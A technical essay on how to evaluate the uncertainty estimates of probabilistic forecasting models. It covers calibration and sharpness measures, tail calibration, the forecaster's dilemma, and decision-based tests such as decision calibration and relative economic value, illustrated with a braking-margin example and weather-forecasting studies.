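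Suppose half of all stops are on dry roads, where prediction errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and half are on wet roads, where it is 3 metres. One model reports the correct standard deviation for each stop. A second reports either 1 or 3 metres at random, with equal probability. The second model's 90% intervals contain only 80% of the outcomes. Relabelling its quantiles widens these intervals to 2.6 or 7.9 metres either side of the prediction, and coverage becomes exactly right at every level. But when the model gives a narrow interval for a wet road, the widened 90% interval still contains the true margin only 62% of the time.

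Levi and colleagues give a similar example that needs no relabelling. They also tested relabelling on 50,000 synthetic points with random standard deviations, and it made the calibration plot almost perfect. They call this result extremely undesirable for safety-critical applications.

Their alternative is to sort the test cases by predicted standard deviation, divide them into groups, and compare the root of the average predicted variance with the root-mean-square error in each group. The expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) is the average gap between the two, as a share of the predicted value. After relabelling, the coin-tossing model predicts standard deviations of 1.67 and 5 metres, but the root-mean-square error is 2.24 metres in both groups, so its ENCE is 45%.

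A model that reports the same distribution for every stop would still get a perfect ENCE. Levi and colleagues therefore add the coefficient of variation of the predicted standard deviations, which is zero for such a model.

| Model | 90% intervals: coverage overall | Coverage on wet roads | ENCE | Coefficient of variation | Average predicted variance | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
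| Correct standard deviation | 90% | 90% | 0% | 0.5 | 5 | 1.13 |
| Coin toss, relabelled | 90% | 80% | 45% | 0.5 | 13.9 | 1.26 |
| Same distribution for every stop | 90% | 80% | 0% | 0 | 5 | 1.19 |

Kuleshov and colleagues measure sharpness, or how concentrated the forecasts are, by the average predicted variance. Forecasters commonly aim to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated. But the first and third models are equally sharp by this measure, although only the first distinguishes wet roads from dry ones. The CRPS ranks the three models sensibly, with the model that assigns uncertainty at random worse than the one that makes no distinction.

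ENCE also does not measure the shape of the distribution. When a model reports A but the margins follow C, its predicted and actual typical errors are both 5 metres. It therefore passes ENCE but fails quantile calibration badly, so the two tests are complementary.

Levi and colleagues applied their method to an object detector that draws boxes around cars and pedestrians in road scenes. The network was overconfident about the position and size of the boxes, with an ENCE between 13% and 25% for the four box coordinates. Multiplying the standard deviations for each coordinate by a single factor, between 1.1 and 1.2, reduced the ENCE to between 5% and 8%. Relabelling the quantiles gave 4% to 13%, so that method also worked reasonably well on a real network, even though its definition of calibration accepts random uncertainty estimates. The detector's design dates from 2016, so these figures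 are mainly of historical interest.

### Sparsification error and negative log-likelihood

The area under the sparsification error curve (AUSE) tests whether high uncertainty goes with large errors. It is the area between two curves, each divided by the average error on all cases: the selective-prediction curve of average absolute errors, and the same curve for the ideal ranking, which rejects the cases with the largest errors first. A lower AUSE is better.

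Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the logarithmic score, summed or averaged over the test cases. It depends on calibration and sharpness together.

In *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression*, Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024) compared these measures on four synthetic datasets. One model was a deep ensemble whose forecasts they merged into a single Gaussian. The table compares this ensemble with the true distribution.

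| Synthetic data | AUSE: ensemble | AUSE: truth | Calibration error: ensemble | Calibration error: truth | NLL: ensemble | NLL: truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant noise | 0.592 | 0.592 | 0.0023 | 0.0003 | −0.88 | −0.90 |
| Noise that varies with the input | 0.233 | 0.231 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Two peaks | 0.007 | 0.518 | 0.0229 | 0.0001 | 0.81 | −0.79 |
| Gap in the training data | 0.602 | 0.545 | 0.0145 | 0.0001 | 36.4 | −1.59 |

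When noise is constant, even the true distribution has a high AUSE, because every input is equally uncertain and ranking inputs by uncertainty cannot separate large errors from small ones. An AUSE of 0.59 is therefore neither good nor bad in itself.

On the data with two peaks, the ensemble predicted values midway between the peaks, where there was no data. Its error was about half the distance between the peaks, and its variance rose with that distance, so the variance ranked the errors almost perfectly. Its calibration error and NLL showed that the predicted distribution was wrong. A second model learned both peaks but had a much worse AUSE of 0.58. Its point prediction was one of the peaks, so its error was either tiny or large, and nothing in the input showed which. AUSE helps assess how wrong a point prediction may be, but a good AUSE is no evidence that the predicted distribution is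 right.

Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues consider calibration error the most stable and interpretable of the measures, though it does not show how wrong a prediction can be. NLL needed more test data to stabilize, but all the measures had done so by about 1,000 cases. That figure applies to averages, not rare events, since a one-in-a-thousand failure would occur about once in a test of that size.

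They also advise against Spearman's rank correlation between uncertainty and error, because it was close to zero in every test. Those values look like the result of a calculation error. Given how the noise varies in their second dataset, the true standard deviations should have a rank correlation of about 0.5 with the errors, but the reported value is 0.03. For the ensemble on the two-peaked data they report −0.04, which is incompatible with a nearly perfect AUSE.

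The tests differ in what they require from a model:

| Test | What the model must supply | A fault that can go undetected |
|---|---|---|
| AUSE | A prediction and any number that ranks uncertainty | All uncertainties are ten times too small |
| Coverage | An interval with a stated level | Too wide for some inputs and too narrow for others |
| ENCE | A mean and a variance | The wrong shape |
| Quantile calibration | Quantiles at every level tested | The uncertainty is unrelated to the input |
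| CRPS | A cumulative distribution, or samples from one | A small error in the probability of a rare event |
| NLL | A density | A small error in the probability of a rare event |

Calibration tests and scoring rules cannot directly evaluate a second-order distribution or a credal set. Because each input has only one observed outcome, the tester must first average the candidate distributions or take an interval from them, and can then test only that average or interval.

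### Why an average score can hide a rare failure

Leaving out C's icy peak made the expected CRPS only 3% worse, and the problem is a general one. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof by Brehmer and Strokorb that, for any proper scoring rule, a forecast with the wrong kind of tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible. For example, mixing a correct Gaussian forecast with a one-in-a-million share of a distribution with much heavier tails hardly changes the average score, but the mixture overstates the probability of extreme outcomes by a factor that grows without limit further into the tail. Allen and colleagues also prove that using several scoring rules together does not solve the problem.

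The usual response is to give more weight to the dangerous outcomes. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome is at most z and 0 otherwise, and w(z) is the weight on threshold z. A weight of 1 everywhere gives the ordinary CRPS, and a weight of 1 below zero and 0 above it gives the version restricted to collisions.

The weighting helps only a little. If the true margins follow C, the expected weighted score is 0.539 for C, 0.557 for A and 0.560 for the main peak alone, so ignoring the ice makes the score only 4% worse. Nearly all of the 0.560 is unavoidable, because even a forecaster who knows the 4% risk of ice cannot tell which stops will be icy.

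Small samples can even reverse the ranking. There is a 44% chance that no collision occurs in 20 stops. In that case, the main-peak model gets a perfect score of zero, while C is penalised a little at every stop for allowing for a collision. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) reports the same effect in simulations. When few or no outcomes fell in the weighted region, the forecast with the lighter tail tended to score better, even if the heavier tail was correct.

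They also found that the ordinary logarithmic score often distinguished forecasts at least as well as the weighted scores did, partly because the most powerful statistical test between two fully specified distributions uses the difference in their log-likelihoods. In the braking example, one collision at −14 metres adds 313 to the main-peak model's NLL but only 4 to C's. A single faulty sensor reading could have the same effect, so someone has to check whether the collision happened.

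### The trap of scoring only the disasters

Comparing models only on the cases in which something went wrong rewards forecasters for always predicting disaster. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma.

In their simulation, the overall distribution of outcomes has a standard deviation of 1. A perfect forecaster knows the mean and spread of each outcome's distribution, a second forecaster knows only the overall distribution, and an "extremist" always adds 2.5 to the perfect forecast.

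| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Overall distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

A model that always predicts an extreme outcome scores best only when the test leaves out the ordinary cases. Choosing cases by their outcome y amounts to multiplying the score by a weight w(y), and the forecast density that scores best is then proportional to w(y) times the true density. For forecast C, if the test used only collisions, a model that predicted a collision near −14 metres at every stop would score best. The threshold-weighted CRPS weights thresholds instead of outcomes, so it still counts every stop and penalises the false alarms.

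The same thing happened with real forecasts of American economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. A model with changing parameters and volatility had the best CRPS and logarithmic score for both series. When Lerch and colleagues scored only the most extreme tenth of the quarters, simpler models did better. On those quarters, the models also appeared to predict inflation a year ahead better than inflation in the current quarter, which makes little sense.

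*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the bias that arises when a retailer checks its forecasts only for days when the strawberries sold out by midday. Even calibrated forecasts look too low on those days. Similarly, accident investigators can learn a great deal about causes from a crash, but to judge whether the predicted probability was wrong, they also need data from the stops that ended safely.

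### Calibration in the tail

Allen and colleagues test whether extreme events, meaning outcomes beyond a threshold, happen as often as predicted and are as severe as predicted when they do. To test frequency, they divide the number of events by the sum of the predicted probabilities across all forecasts. The ratio should be close to 1. To test severity, they take the part of each forecast beyond the threshold, rescale it to a total probability of 1, and check its quantile calibration.

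Suppose a model reports A for 10,000 stops whose margins follow C. It predicts about 230 collisions, but about 400 occur, 1.76 times as many. Nearly all of these collisions would rank among the most severe 0.1% of those predicted by A. Checking both the frequency and severity of collisions therefore reveals a large error that looks small in average scores.

Testing severity alone would bring back the forecaster's dilemma, because the test uses only the cases in which the event occurred. A model that predicted a collision at every stop could predict the severity of the actual crashes perfectly and would fail only a test of how often collisions happen.

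Allen and colleagues' main application was forecasting rainfall one day ahead at 112 stations in central Europe. They compared two ways of correcting a weather model's output, one using a logistic distribution and the other a distribution designed for extremes. The logistic version had a CRPS about 1% better, but its tails were much too light. They describe the other version as calibrated in the tail, but their formal tests are less clear, since they reject its predicted severity at a threshold of 5 mm. Those tests probably reject too easily, because they treat all the observations as independent and nearby stations often record the same storm.

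Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, trained the same network 100 times to predict wind speeds at 124 British weather stations, changing only the randomness in training. All 100 networks had nearly the same CRPS and good overall calibration. But for winds above 12.5 metres per second, which make up about 2.5% of the data, their calibration ranged from reasonably good to very poor. A team that trains one network and checks only its average score therefore leaves its calibration for high winds largely to chance.

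They then tried adding two terms to the training loss, a threshold-weighted CRPS and a direct penalty on tail miscalibration. The table shows the average change in three types of model.

| Model | Weighted CRPS: tail miscalibration | Weighted CRPS: ordinary CRPS | Direct penalty: tail miscalibration | Direct penalty: ordinary CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear model | 45% lower | 0.1% worse | 65% lower | 4.8% worse |
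| Network with a fixed distribution shape | 49% lower | 0.1% worse | 2% lower | 0.1% worse |
| Generative network | 49% lower | 0.2% worse | 57% lower | 1.0% worse |

The weighted CRPS is the more attractive option here because it nearly halved tail miscalibration with almost no loss of average accuracy, and the direct penalty made overall calibration worse in all three models. However, the strengths of the two additions are not comparable, so a different setting could change this preference. The weighted CRPS on the test data improved by less than 0.5% in each case, which confirms that a tail-weighted score can barely change even when the tail becomes much more reliable.

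### Groups of inputs and changed conditions

Good calibration over a whole test set can hide opposite errors in different parts of it. Landsgesell and colleagues note that averaging signed coverage errors across datasets has the same weakness. If 90% intervals contain 85% of the outcomes on one dataset and 95% on another, the average error is zero. They therefore average the absolute errors, which gives five percentage points in this example.

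Allen and colleagues also apply their tail test within groups of cases, sorted by something known before the outcome, such as the road surface. The tester checks frequency and severity in each group. Sorting by inputs or forecasts does not cause the forecaster's dilemma, because the outcome does not affect which cases are chosen. In one of their simulations, a forecaster who ignores all inputs passes the tail test overall but fails it within groups.

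Such tests need a lot of data. Estimating the frequency ratio to within about 10% takes roughly 100 events. That requires 2,500 stops in each group if 4% of stops end in a collision, or 100,000 if one in a thousand does.

Uncertainty estimates need separate tests for conditions that differ from training. In the last of Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues' synthetic datasets, the test inputs filled a gap in the training inputs. The ensemble gave many of the actual outcomes there almost no probability, as its NLL of 36 shows. A team that looked only at AUSE would have missed this failure, because the ensemble's AUSE was only slightly worse than that of the true distribution.

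Another test added increasing amounts of noise to the images used by a network that estimates depth by matching views from two cameras. The average matching error rose from 1.0 to 5.5 pixels, while AUSE fell from 0.159 to 0.099 and calibration error fell from 0.27 to 0.17. By both measures, the uncertainty estimates appeared to improve, although NLL more than doubled.

Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues take the falling values as a sign that the network can quantify uncertainty under noise. But their training method tends to produce forecasts that are too spread out, so the values may have fallen because the errors grew to match distributions that were too wide for clean images. AUSE is also relative to the average error, and in pixels the gap between the network's ranking and the ideal one grew from about 0.16 to 0.54. A test under changed conditions should therefore report the size of the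 errors next to every relative measure of uncertainty.

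## How uncertainty estimates are judged by the decisions they support

Calibration tests and standard scoring rules evaluate forecasts the same way for every user. In a test based on decisions, the tester assigns a loss to each combination of action and outcome, works out how a user would act on the forecasts, and adds up the losses.

### The stopping margins with prices attached

Suppose hard braking has a loss of 1 and always prevents a collision, a collision has a loss of 30, and forecasts A, B and C are all correct and occur equally often. If the car never brakes hard, the average loss per stop is 30 × (2.3% + 0% + 4%) / 3 = 0.63. Other braking rules give different average losses.

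| Rule | Forecasts that lead to hard braking | Average cost per stop |
|---|---|---|
| Never brake hard | None | 0.63 |
| Always brake hard | A, B and C | 1.00 |
| Brake on the highest entropy | A | 0.73 |
| Brake on the largest average distance from the median | B | 0.96 |
| Brake if the central 90% interval includes zero | None | 0.63 |
| Brake if the central 95% interval includes zero | C | 0.56 |
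| Brake if the central 99% interval includes zero | A and C | 0.67 |
| Brake if the collision probability exceeds 1 in 30 | C | 0.56 |

The entropy rule does worse than ignoring uncertainty. The car brakes on A, incurring a loss of 1 to avoid an expected loss of only 0.68, but keeps driving on C, where the expected loss is 1.2. The CRPS-based measure and the integrated volume also rank A as the most uncertain, so they lead to the same loss of 0.73. Variance is equal for all three forecasts, so it cannot help decide when to brake.

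The 95% interval gives the best result here only because of the losses assumed in this example. A central 95% interval includes zero when the collision probability is above 2.5%, and a 99% interval does so above 0.5%. The interval that matches a limit of 1 in 30 has a coverage of 93.3%, which is not a conventional level.

### Decision calibration

An operator would like to know what a braking rule will cost before using it on the road. The forecasts offer an estimate: for each stop, draw an imagined outcome from the forecast and charge for the action that the rule would take. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, call a model decision calibrated if such estimates are right on average. In symbols,

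E[L(δ(P), Ŷ)] = E[L(δ(P), Y)]

where P is the forecast, δ is the rule that turns it into an action, Ŷ is an outcome drawn from P, and Y is the real outcome. The equation must hold for every loss L in a chosen family, and for every rule δ that would be best under some loss in that family.

Users of such a model can correctly predict their own average loss. They also cannot lower it by borrowing a rule designed for someone else's losses, because the predicted losses of both rules are correct and the borrowed rule's is at least as high as that of the user's own best rule.

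A model that reports A at every stop when the margins follow C fails this test. It estimates the loss from carrying on as 0.68, so the car carries on. The actual loss is 1.2, compared with 1 if the car had braked every time.

For classification, Zhao and colleagues prove that decision calibration is the same as distribution calibration if the family of losses includes every possible loss. Distribution calibration requires the labels to follow the stated probabilities among all inputs that receive the same forecast. Checking this takes an impractical amount of data, because the number of possible forecasts grows exponentially with the number of classes. If users choose among at most K actions, the data needed grows only polynomially with K and the number of classes. This is possible because a user with a fixed loss can merge all the forecasts that lead to the same action.

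Zhao and colleagues' repair algorithm searches for the division of forecasts among K actions with the largest average gap between predicted and actual labels, corrects the forecasts in each group, and repeats. They tested it on photographs of skin lesions in seven categories. In an example where a hospital decides whether to treat, the actual loss was usually much higher than the predicted loss before the repair and almost equal to it afterwards. Across 500 randomly generated losses with three actions, the gap shrank within about five rounds but the actual losses fell only slightly, so the repair mainly gave users a more accurate idea of their losses. They also warn that the guarantee concerns averages, so a hospital can rely on it for its patients as a group but cannot promise any one patient a low expected loss.

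*Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to numerical outcomes. A predicted mean is enough to calculate a user's expected loss only when the loss is linear in the outcome. Risk-averse users give extra weight to extreme losses, so their losses are not linear. Tang and colleagues therefore write the loss as a weighted sum of m features of the outcome y, and the model predicts the average of each feature. Squared error needs only a constant, y and y², but a broad family of losses can need a very large or even infinite number of features.

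They prove that if users always take the action with the lowest predicted loss, testing for decision calibration requires a number of examples that grows at least with the square root of m. The number required does not depend on m if users instead choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(−β × predicted loss). For instance, with predicted losses of 1 for braking and 1.2 for carrying on, and β set to 10, the car would brake 88% of the time. Choosing this way is a reasonable model of people, who are inconsistent, but an engineer would not want a brake controller to choose at random. The guarantee presumably becomes harder to obtain as β grows and users get closer to always taking the action with the lowest predicted loss.

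### Threshold calibration for regression

Many safety decisions depend on whether a quantity will exceed a limit. Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration*, show that ordinary quantile calibration is not enough to predict the loss from such decisions.

The model that assigned its standard deviations by coin toss, and passed quantile calibration after relabelling, shows why. Suppose it faces the same even mix of dry and wet roads, and the predicted margin is always 5 metres. The relabelled model then gives a collision probability of 1.2% when the toss selects the narrow distribution and 9.6% when it selects the wide one. The true rate is 2.4% in both groups, because the toss is independent of the road surface. With the same losses as before, the car brakes when the distribution is wide and continues when it is narrow.

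| Model | Predicted cost per stop | Actual cost per stop |
|---|---|---|
| Correct standard deviations | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Coin toss, relabelled | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Coin toss, after threshold calibration | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Never braking would cost 0.72, so the relabelled model is worse than useless, and the operator would not learn this from its forecasts.

Write F(y) for the predicted probability that the outcome is at most y. Threshold calibration requires

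P(F(Y) ≤ c | F(y₀) ≤ α) = c

for every limit y₀ and all probabilities α and c. In words, the quantiles must be calibrated among the cases in which the model considers an outcome below the limit unlikely, wherever one draws the line. Comparing two nearby values of α isolates the cases with F(y₀) = α. Among these, the outcome is below y₀ exactly when it is below its own predicted α-quantile, which happens with probability α. The stated probability is therefore right in every group on which a threshold rule could act. Sahoo and colleagues prove that the condition is both necessary and sufficient for predicting the average loss of every threshold decision.

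To enforce threshold calibration, their algorithm finds the limit and the probability with the worst violation, splits the cases at that point, recalibrates the quantiles on each side, and repeats. They tested it on patients' length of stay in hospital, among other data, with simulated users who had 50 different limits and 50 different cost ratios. Threshold calibration reduced the gap between predicted and actual loss more than any alternative. Ordinary quantile calibration did not reliably reduce it on a protein dataset. Full distribution calibration did well with Gaussian forecasts, but with a more flexible family it increased both the gap and the actual loss, probably because too few forecasts were similar enough to learn from.

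In the coin-toss example, the repaired model estimates the expected loss accurately. But it gives every stop the same forecast, so it still does not distinguish wet roads from dry ones. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always reports the overall distribution of outcomes is threshold calibrated but may still lead to decisions with high losses.

### Calibration decision loss

A calibration error matters to a user only if it changes what the user does. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives the example of a forecaster who announces a 40% chance of rain on half of all days and 60% on the others, when the true frequencies are 20% and 80%. The average error is 20 percentage points. Yet someone who takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not loses nothing, because the true frequencies lead to the same choices.

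Other users do lose by trusting the forecast. Suppose a user's loss is 0.3 for carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.7 for getting wet, so that taking an umbrella is worthwhile when the chance of rain is above 30%. This user takes one when the forecast is 40%, but it rains on only 20% of those days, so the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Leaving it at home would give an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The forecast is 40% on half of all days, so trusting it adds 0.10 to the expected loss on those days, or 0.05 averaged over all days.

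Calibration decision loss is the largest such extra loss over all decisions whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. If it is small, nobody with bounded payoffs loses much by taking the forecasts at face value. Hu and Wu relate it to the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies:

ECE² ≤ calibration decision loss ≤ 2 × ECE

For the rain forecaster, the calibration decision loss is therefore between 0.04 and 0.4.

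In general, no finite sample is enough to estimate this measure even roughly, because its definition lets the user reinterpret every possible forecast value separately (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, 2025). Estimation becomes feasible if users may only reinterpret forecasts in a way that keeps their order, which for a yes-or-no action amounts to moving the threshold. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) makes a similar compromise by checking calibration over ranges of predicted probability instead of at single values.

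The ECE inequality and these estimation results hold only for yes-or-no outcomes. Hu and Wu's definition also covers outcomes with several categories, and they can compute the loss for these, but their main theorems are for two categories. In their survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) list four things a good measure of approximate calibration should do, one of which is to extend to regression, and report that no existing measure does all four. A team can turn a regression forecast into a yes-or-no forecast by fixing an event, such as a margin below zero, but the result then doesn't cover other events, such as a margin below 6 metres.

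The bounded payoffs also make the guarantee weak for rare disasters. If a collision has a loss of 1 and braking has a loss of 1/30, a calibration decision loss of 0.01 limits the extra loss per stop to 0.3 times the loss from braking, which is already about half the loss from never braking. If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as braking, the same 0.01 allows an extra loss per stop of ten times the loss from braking every time.

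### Value curves from weather forecasting

Meteorologists have long had to serve users with different costs. Their standard tool is the cost-loss model, in which a user can pay C for protection or risk a loss L if the event happens. Only the ratio α = C/L matters, and the user should pay when the probability of the event exceeds α. The relative economic value of a forecast is 0 if it is no better than the best fixed policy (always or never protecting), 1 if it is as good as perfect foresight, and negative if the user would do better to ignore it. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) calculates the user's expected cost from the event's frequency s, the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F. The value is

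V(α) = [min(α, s) − α(Hs + F(1 − s)) − s(1 − H)] / [min(α, s) − αs]

The ratio s is the saving compared with the best fixed policy, divided by the saving from perfect foresight. For the car, s is 2.1%.

| Cost of a collision, in units of braking | Value of the collision-probability rule | Value of the highest-entropy rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.34 | −0.68 |
| 48 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| 30 | 0.11 | −0.17 |
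| 20 | 0 | −0.46 |

The entropy rule has a positive value only if a collision costs between 44 and 50 times as much as braking, and even then its value is close to zero. Plotting such values against the cost-loss ratio α gives a curve that shows users the value at their own ratio. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026) uses AI weather models to decide when to send out repair crews before power cuts. Its curve peaks at 0.377 for forecasts one day ahead and 0.302 for forecasts five days ahead. The peak is at a cost-loss ratio of 0.022, close to the frequency of the event, as the theory predicts, and users far from that ratio gain less.

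Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, used relative economic value to measure what a distribution adds to a single forecast. They started from Aardvark Weather, an AI model that turns raw observations into one forecast with no uncertainty estimate. They added randomness at two points and retrained to produce an ensemble of 49 forecasts. They measured the value for readings in the top and bottom tenth at each location, averaged over six variables such as temperature and wind.

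Ten days ahead, the single forecast had a maximum value of 0.07 and the ensemble 0.32. The error of the ensemble's mean was only 13.6% lower than that of the single forecast, so comparing average errors would have shown a much smaller improvement. A single forecast gives every user the same hits and false alarms, whatever their costs, but an ensemble lets a user who fears the event act when a few members predict it and a user with expensive protection wait until most do. Retraining also improved the mean forecast, so the gain in value cannot be attributed entirely to having an ensemble. One day ahead, the ensemble's CRPS was still 71% worse than that of the ensemble European forecasters use operationally, and after ten days it was 9% to 17% worse.

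Published curves often show the potential value rather than the value users would get. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* and *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a paper on AI forecasts of extreme rain, both try many probability thresholds for each cost-loss ratio and report the best result, which hides miscalibration. If a model halved all the car's collision probabilities, C would appear as 2%, and an operator with a limit of 3.3% would never brake and would gain nothing. The potential value would still be 0.11, because the best threshold in hindsight would also halve. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) instead uses the cost-loss ratio as the threshold, which is the fairer test for anyone who plans to take the probabilities literally.

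### Two weather models with similar scores

Value curves assume two actions and one event. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, allow any actions and costs. They compared ArchesWeatherGen, an AI model, with the European weather centre's physics-based ensemble, using 50 forecasts from each throughout 2021.

One task was to protect crops from frost. Raeth and Ludwig varied the temperature at which plants die from −4 to 4 °C, and the cost of protecting needlessly relative to failing to protect. The two models had a similar CRPS for temperature, but fifteen days ahead, the AI model would have lowered costs by up to 15% for farmers with hardy crops and raised them by up to 11% for farmers with sensitive crops. In a task about heat warnings, the AI model lowered costs by up to 9% at high temperature limits ten days ahead. In a third task, wind farms had to promise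 an amount of power, and the models hardly differed. Raeth and Ludwig suggest that this decision depends on the whole range of wind speeds, much as the CRPS does.

Raeth and Ludwig also report a "cost gap", the absolute difference between the expected and the observed cost, and found it up to 19% smaller for the AI model in some frost tasks and up to 15% larger in others. These figures are harder to interpret because the gap is calculated for each forecast before averaging. Even a perfect forecaster therefore has a gap, and a dishonest one can have a smaller gap. Suppose a collision costs 20, so that carrying on is right under forecast C. An honest forecaster expects a cost of 0.8 and observes either 0 or 20, for an average gap of 1.54. A forecaster who denies any risk expects 0 and has an average gap of 0.80. Averaging the costs first, as in the original definition of decision calibration,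 avoids this problem. The observed costs are not affected by it, and they support the paper's main conclusion that forecasts with similar scores can lead to different costs.

### How people decide from displayed uncertainty

These tests assume a user who computes the best action, but people have to read the uncertainty off a display. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), whose work Raeth and Ludwig cite, asked volunteers to play the manager of a road maintenance company. Each night they could pay to salt the roads or risk a larger penalty if the roads froze. Volunteers who received uncertainty estimates with the temperature forecast made better decisions than those who received the temperature alone. Advice on whether to salt did not help by itself, but combining it with the uncertainty estimate gave the best results. This suggests a warning system should show both the recommended action and the probability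 behind it.

Fernandes and colleagues (2018) came closer to comparing partial summaries with whole distributions. They paid volunteers according to how well they decided when to leave for a bus. Some volunteers saw a written statement of uncertainty, and others saw a picture of the whole distribution. One picture was a quantile dot plot, which shows a distribution as equally likely dots. Volunteers who saw a plot with 50 dots earned 97% of the best possible expected payoff, five percentage points more than those who saw no uncertainty. A plot of the cumulative distribution did nearly as well. Both did better than the written statements, whose usefulness depended on which probability they gave.

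A dot plot of forecast C with 50 dots would have two dots near −14 metres, so a driver could see that ice was possible. C's central 90% interval runs from 8.7 to 12.6 metres, and a driver who assumed a bell curve would conclude from it that a collision was practically impossible. *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter* (2026) sets out to test whether people read intervals this way, and notes that no earlier work had shown it directly. The alternative display in that study shows nine individual forecasts, and it is unclear whether nine are enough to convey a distribution's shape. For C they often would not be, because nine random draws would include no icy outcome 69% of the time.

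People can read a display correctly and still make a bad decision. *Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms* (2025) reviews this research and notes that many evaluations tested only whether people could perceive a probability, not what they did with it. The bus experiment is stronger evidence because participants' payment depended on their decisions, but the stakes were small and none of the possible outcomes was a rare disaster. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* advises against drawing general conclusions from any single experiment. An operator who wants to know how drivers or clinicians will react should test the actual display on them.

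### Disputed costs, rare harms and other users

The most common objection to decision-based tests is that nobody knows the costs. Raeth and Ludwig searched for weather-dependent decisions with explicit cost functions and found none, perhaps because companies and governments prefer to keep them private. They had to invent plausible cost functions, but note that economists and insurers have methods for estimating real ones.

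A rough range for how bad one outcome is relative to another is often enough to choose a decision rule. For the car, never braking is best if a collision is less than 25 times as bad as braking, braking on C alone is best between 25 and 44 times, and braking on both A and C is best from 44 to about 12 million times. Two engineers who judged a collision to be 100 times and 100,000 times as bad as braking would therefore program the same rule.

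Raeth and Ludwig note that every proper scoring rule corresponds to some assumption about how bad different errors are, so a team that selects a model by its CRPS has accepted the assumption built into that score, even if it never chose one itself. The entropy rule brakes on A and carries on under C, and no single assumption about how bad a collision is relative to braking justifies both. Braking on A is justified only if a collision is more than 44 times as bad as braking, and carrying on under C only if it is less than 25 times as bad.

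None of this resolves a conflict of interests. If a manufacturer assigns a loss of 20 to a collision and a regulator assigns 1,000, they will disagree about whether to brake under forecast C, however good the model is. With the regulator's figure, carrying on under C has an expected loss of 40 per stop, while braking has a loss of 1. From the calculation, both sides can at least see that they disagree about the loss from a collision and not about the forecast.

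The benefit of an uncertainty estimate is harder to measure when the harm it helps prevent is rare. If a collision counts as a loss of 30, braking on C instead of never braking reduces the average loss by 0.067 per stop, but the reduction varies greatly from stop to stop because it comes entirely from avoided collisions. Establishing this benefit with 95% confidence would take about 10,000 recorded stops, including around 200 collisions, and few developers could or should collect such data on public roads.

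Existing forecasts also tend to be least valuable for the rarest and worst events. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* reports that models provided little value for rain, wind and pressure patterns at cost-loss ratios below 0.01, where a user would act on a probability of less than 1%. Ensemble size can add to the problem, since the smallest nonzero probability from a 50-member ensemble is 2%. In *Beyond Mean Solar Wind Conditions* (2026), which forecasts geomagnetic disturbances, the basic model helped fewer users as the events became more extreme. The decline was smaller for a version that included data on solar wind turbulence, so some of it was due to missing inputs rather than rarity itself.

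One response is to test on near misses, which are more common, but this can mislead. Margins below 3 metres occur in 8.1% of stops under A and 4.0% under C, so near misses would make A look more dangerous than C. Staged stops on an icy test track are better evidence, provided that the team separately estimates how often such ice occurs. A user can also allow for error in the probabilities. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) derives how far to move a decision threshold when the calibration error has a known upper limit. The adjustment matters most for thresholds near 0 or 1, where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

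The last objection is that a model chosen for one decision may fail at another, as the frost results show. A single decision can also leave large errors undetected. If the only test is whether to brake at a limit of 1 in 30, a model that gives C a collision probability of 90% does as well as one that gives the correct 4%. The vehicle brakes with either model, and both correctly predict the loss of 1. If the loss from a collision falls to 10, the vehicle carries on under C with the correct model, at an expected loss of 0.4, but still brakes with the other, at a loss of 1.

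Threshold calibration addresses part of this problem. It covers every limit and cost ratio at once, but not decisions with several actions. A supplier with many customers can still train the model with a strictly proper score, but should also report the average cost for each customer's decision. If the report omits a customer's decision, that customer should ask for a new test, even if the model has the best scores on all the others.
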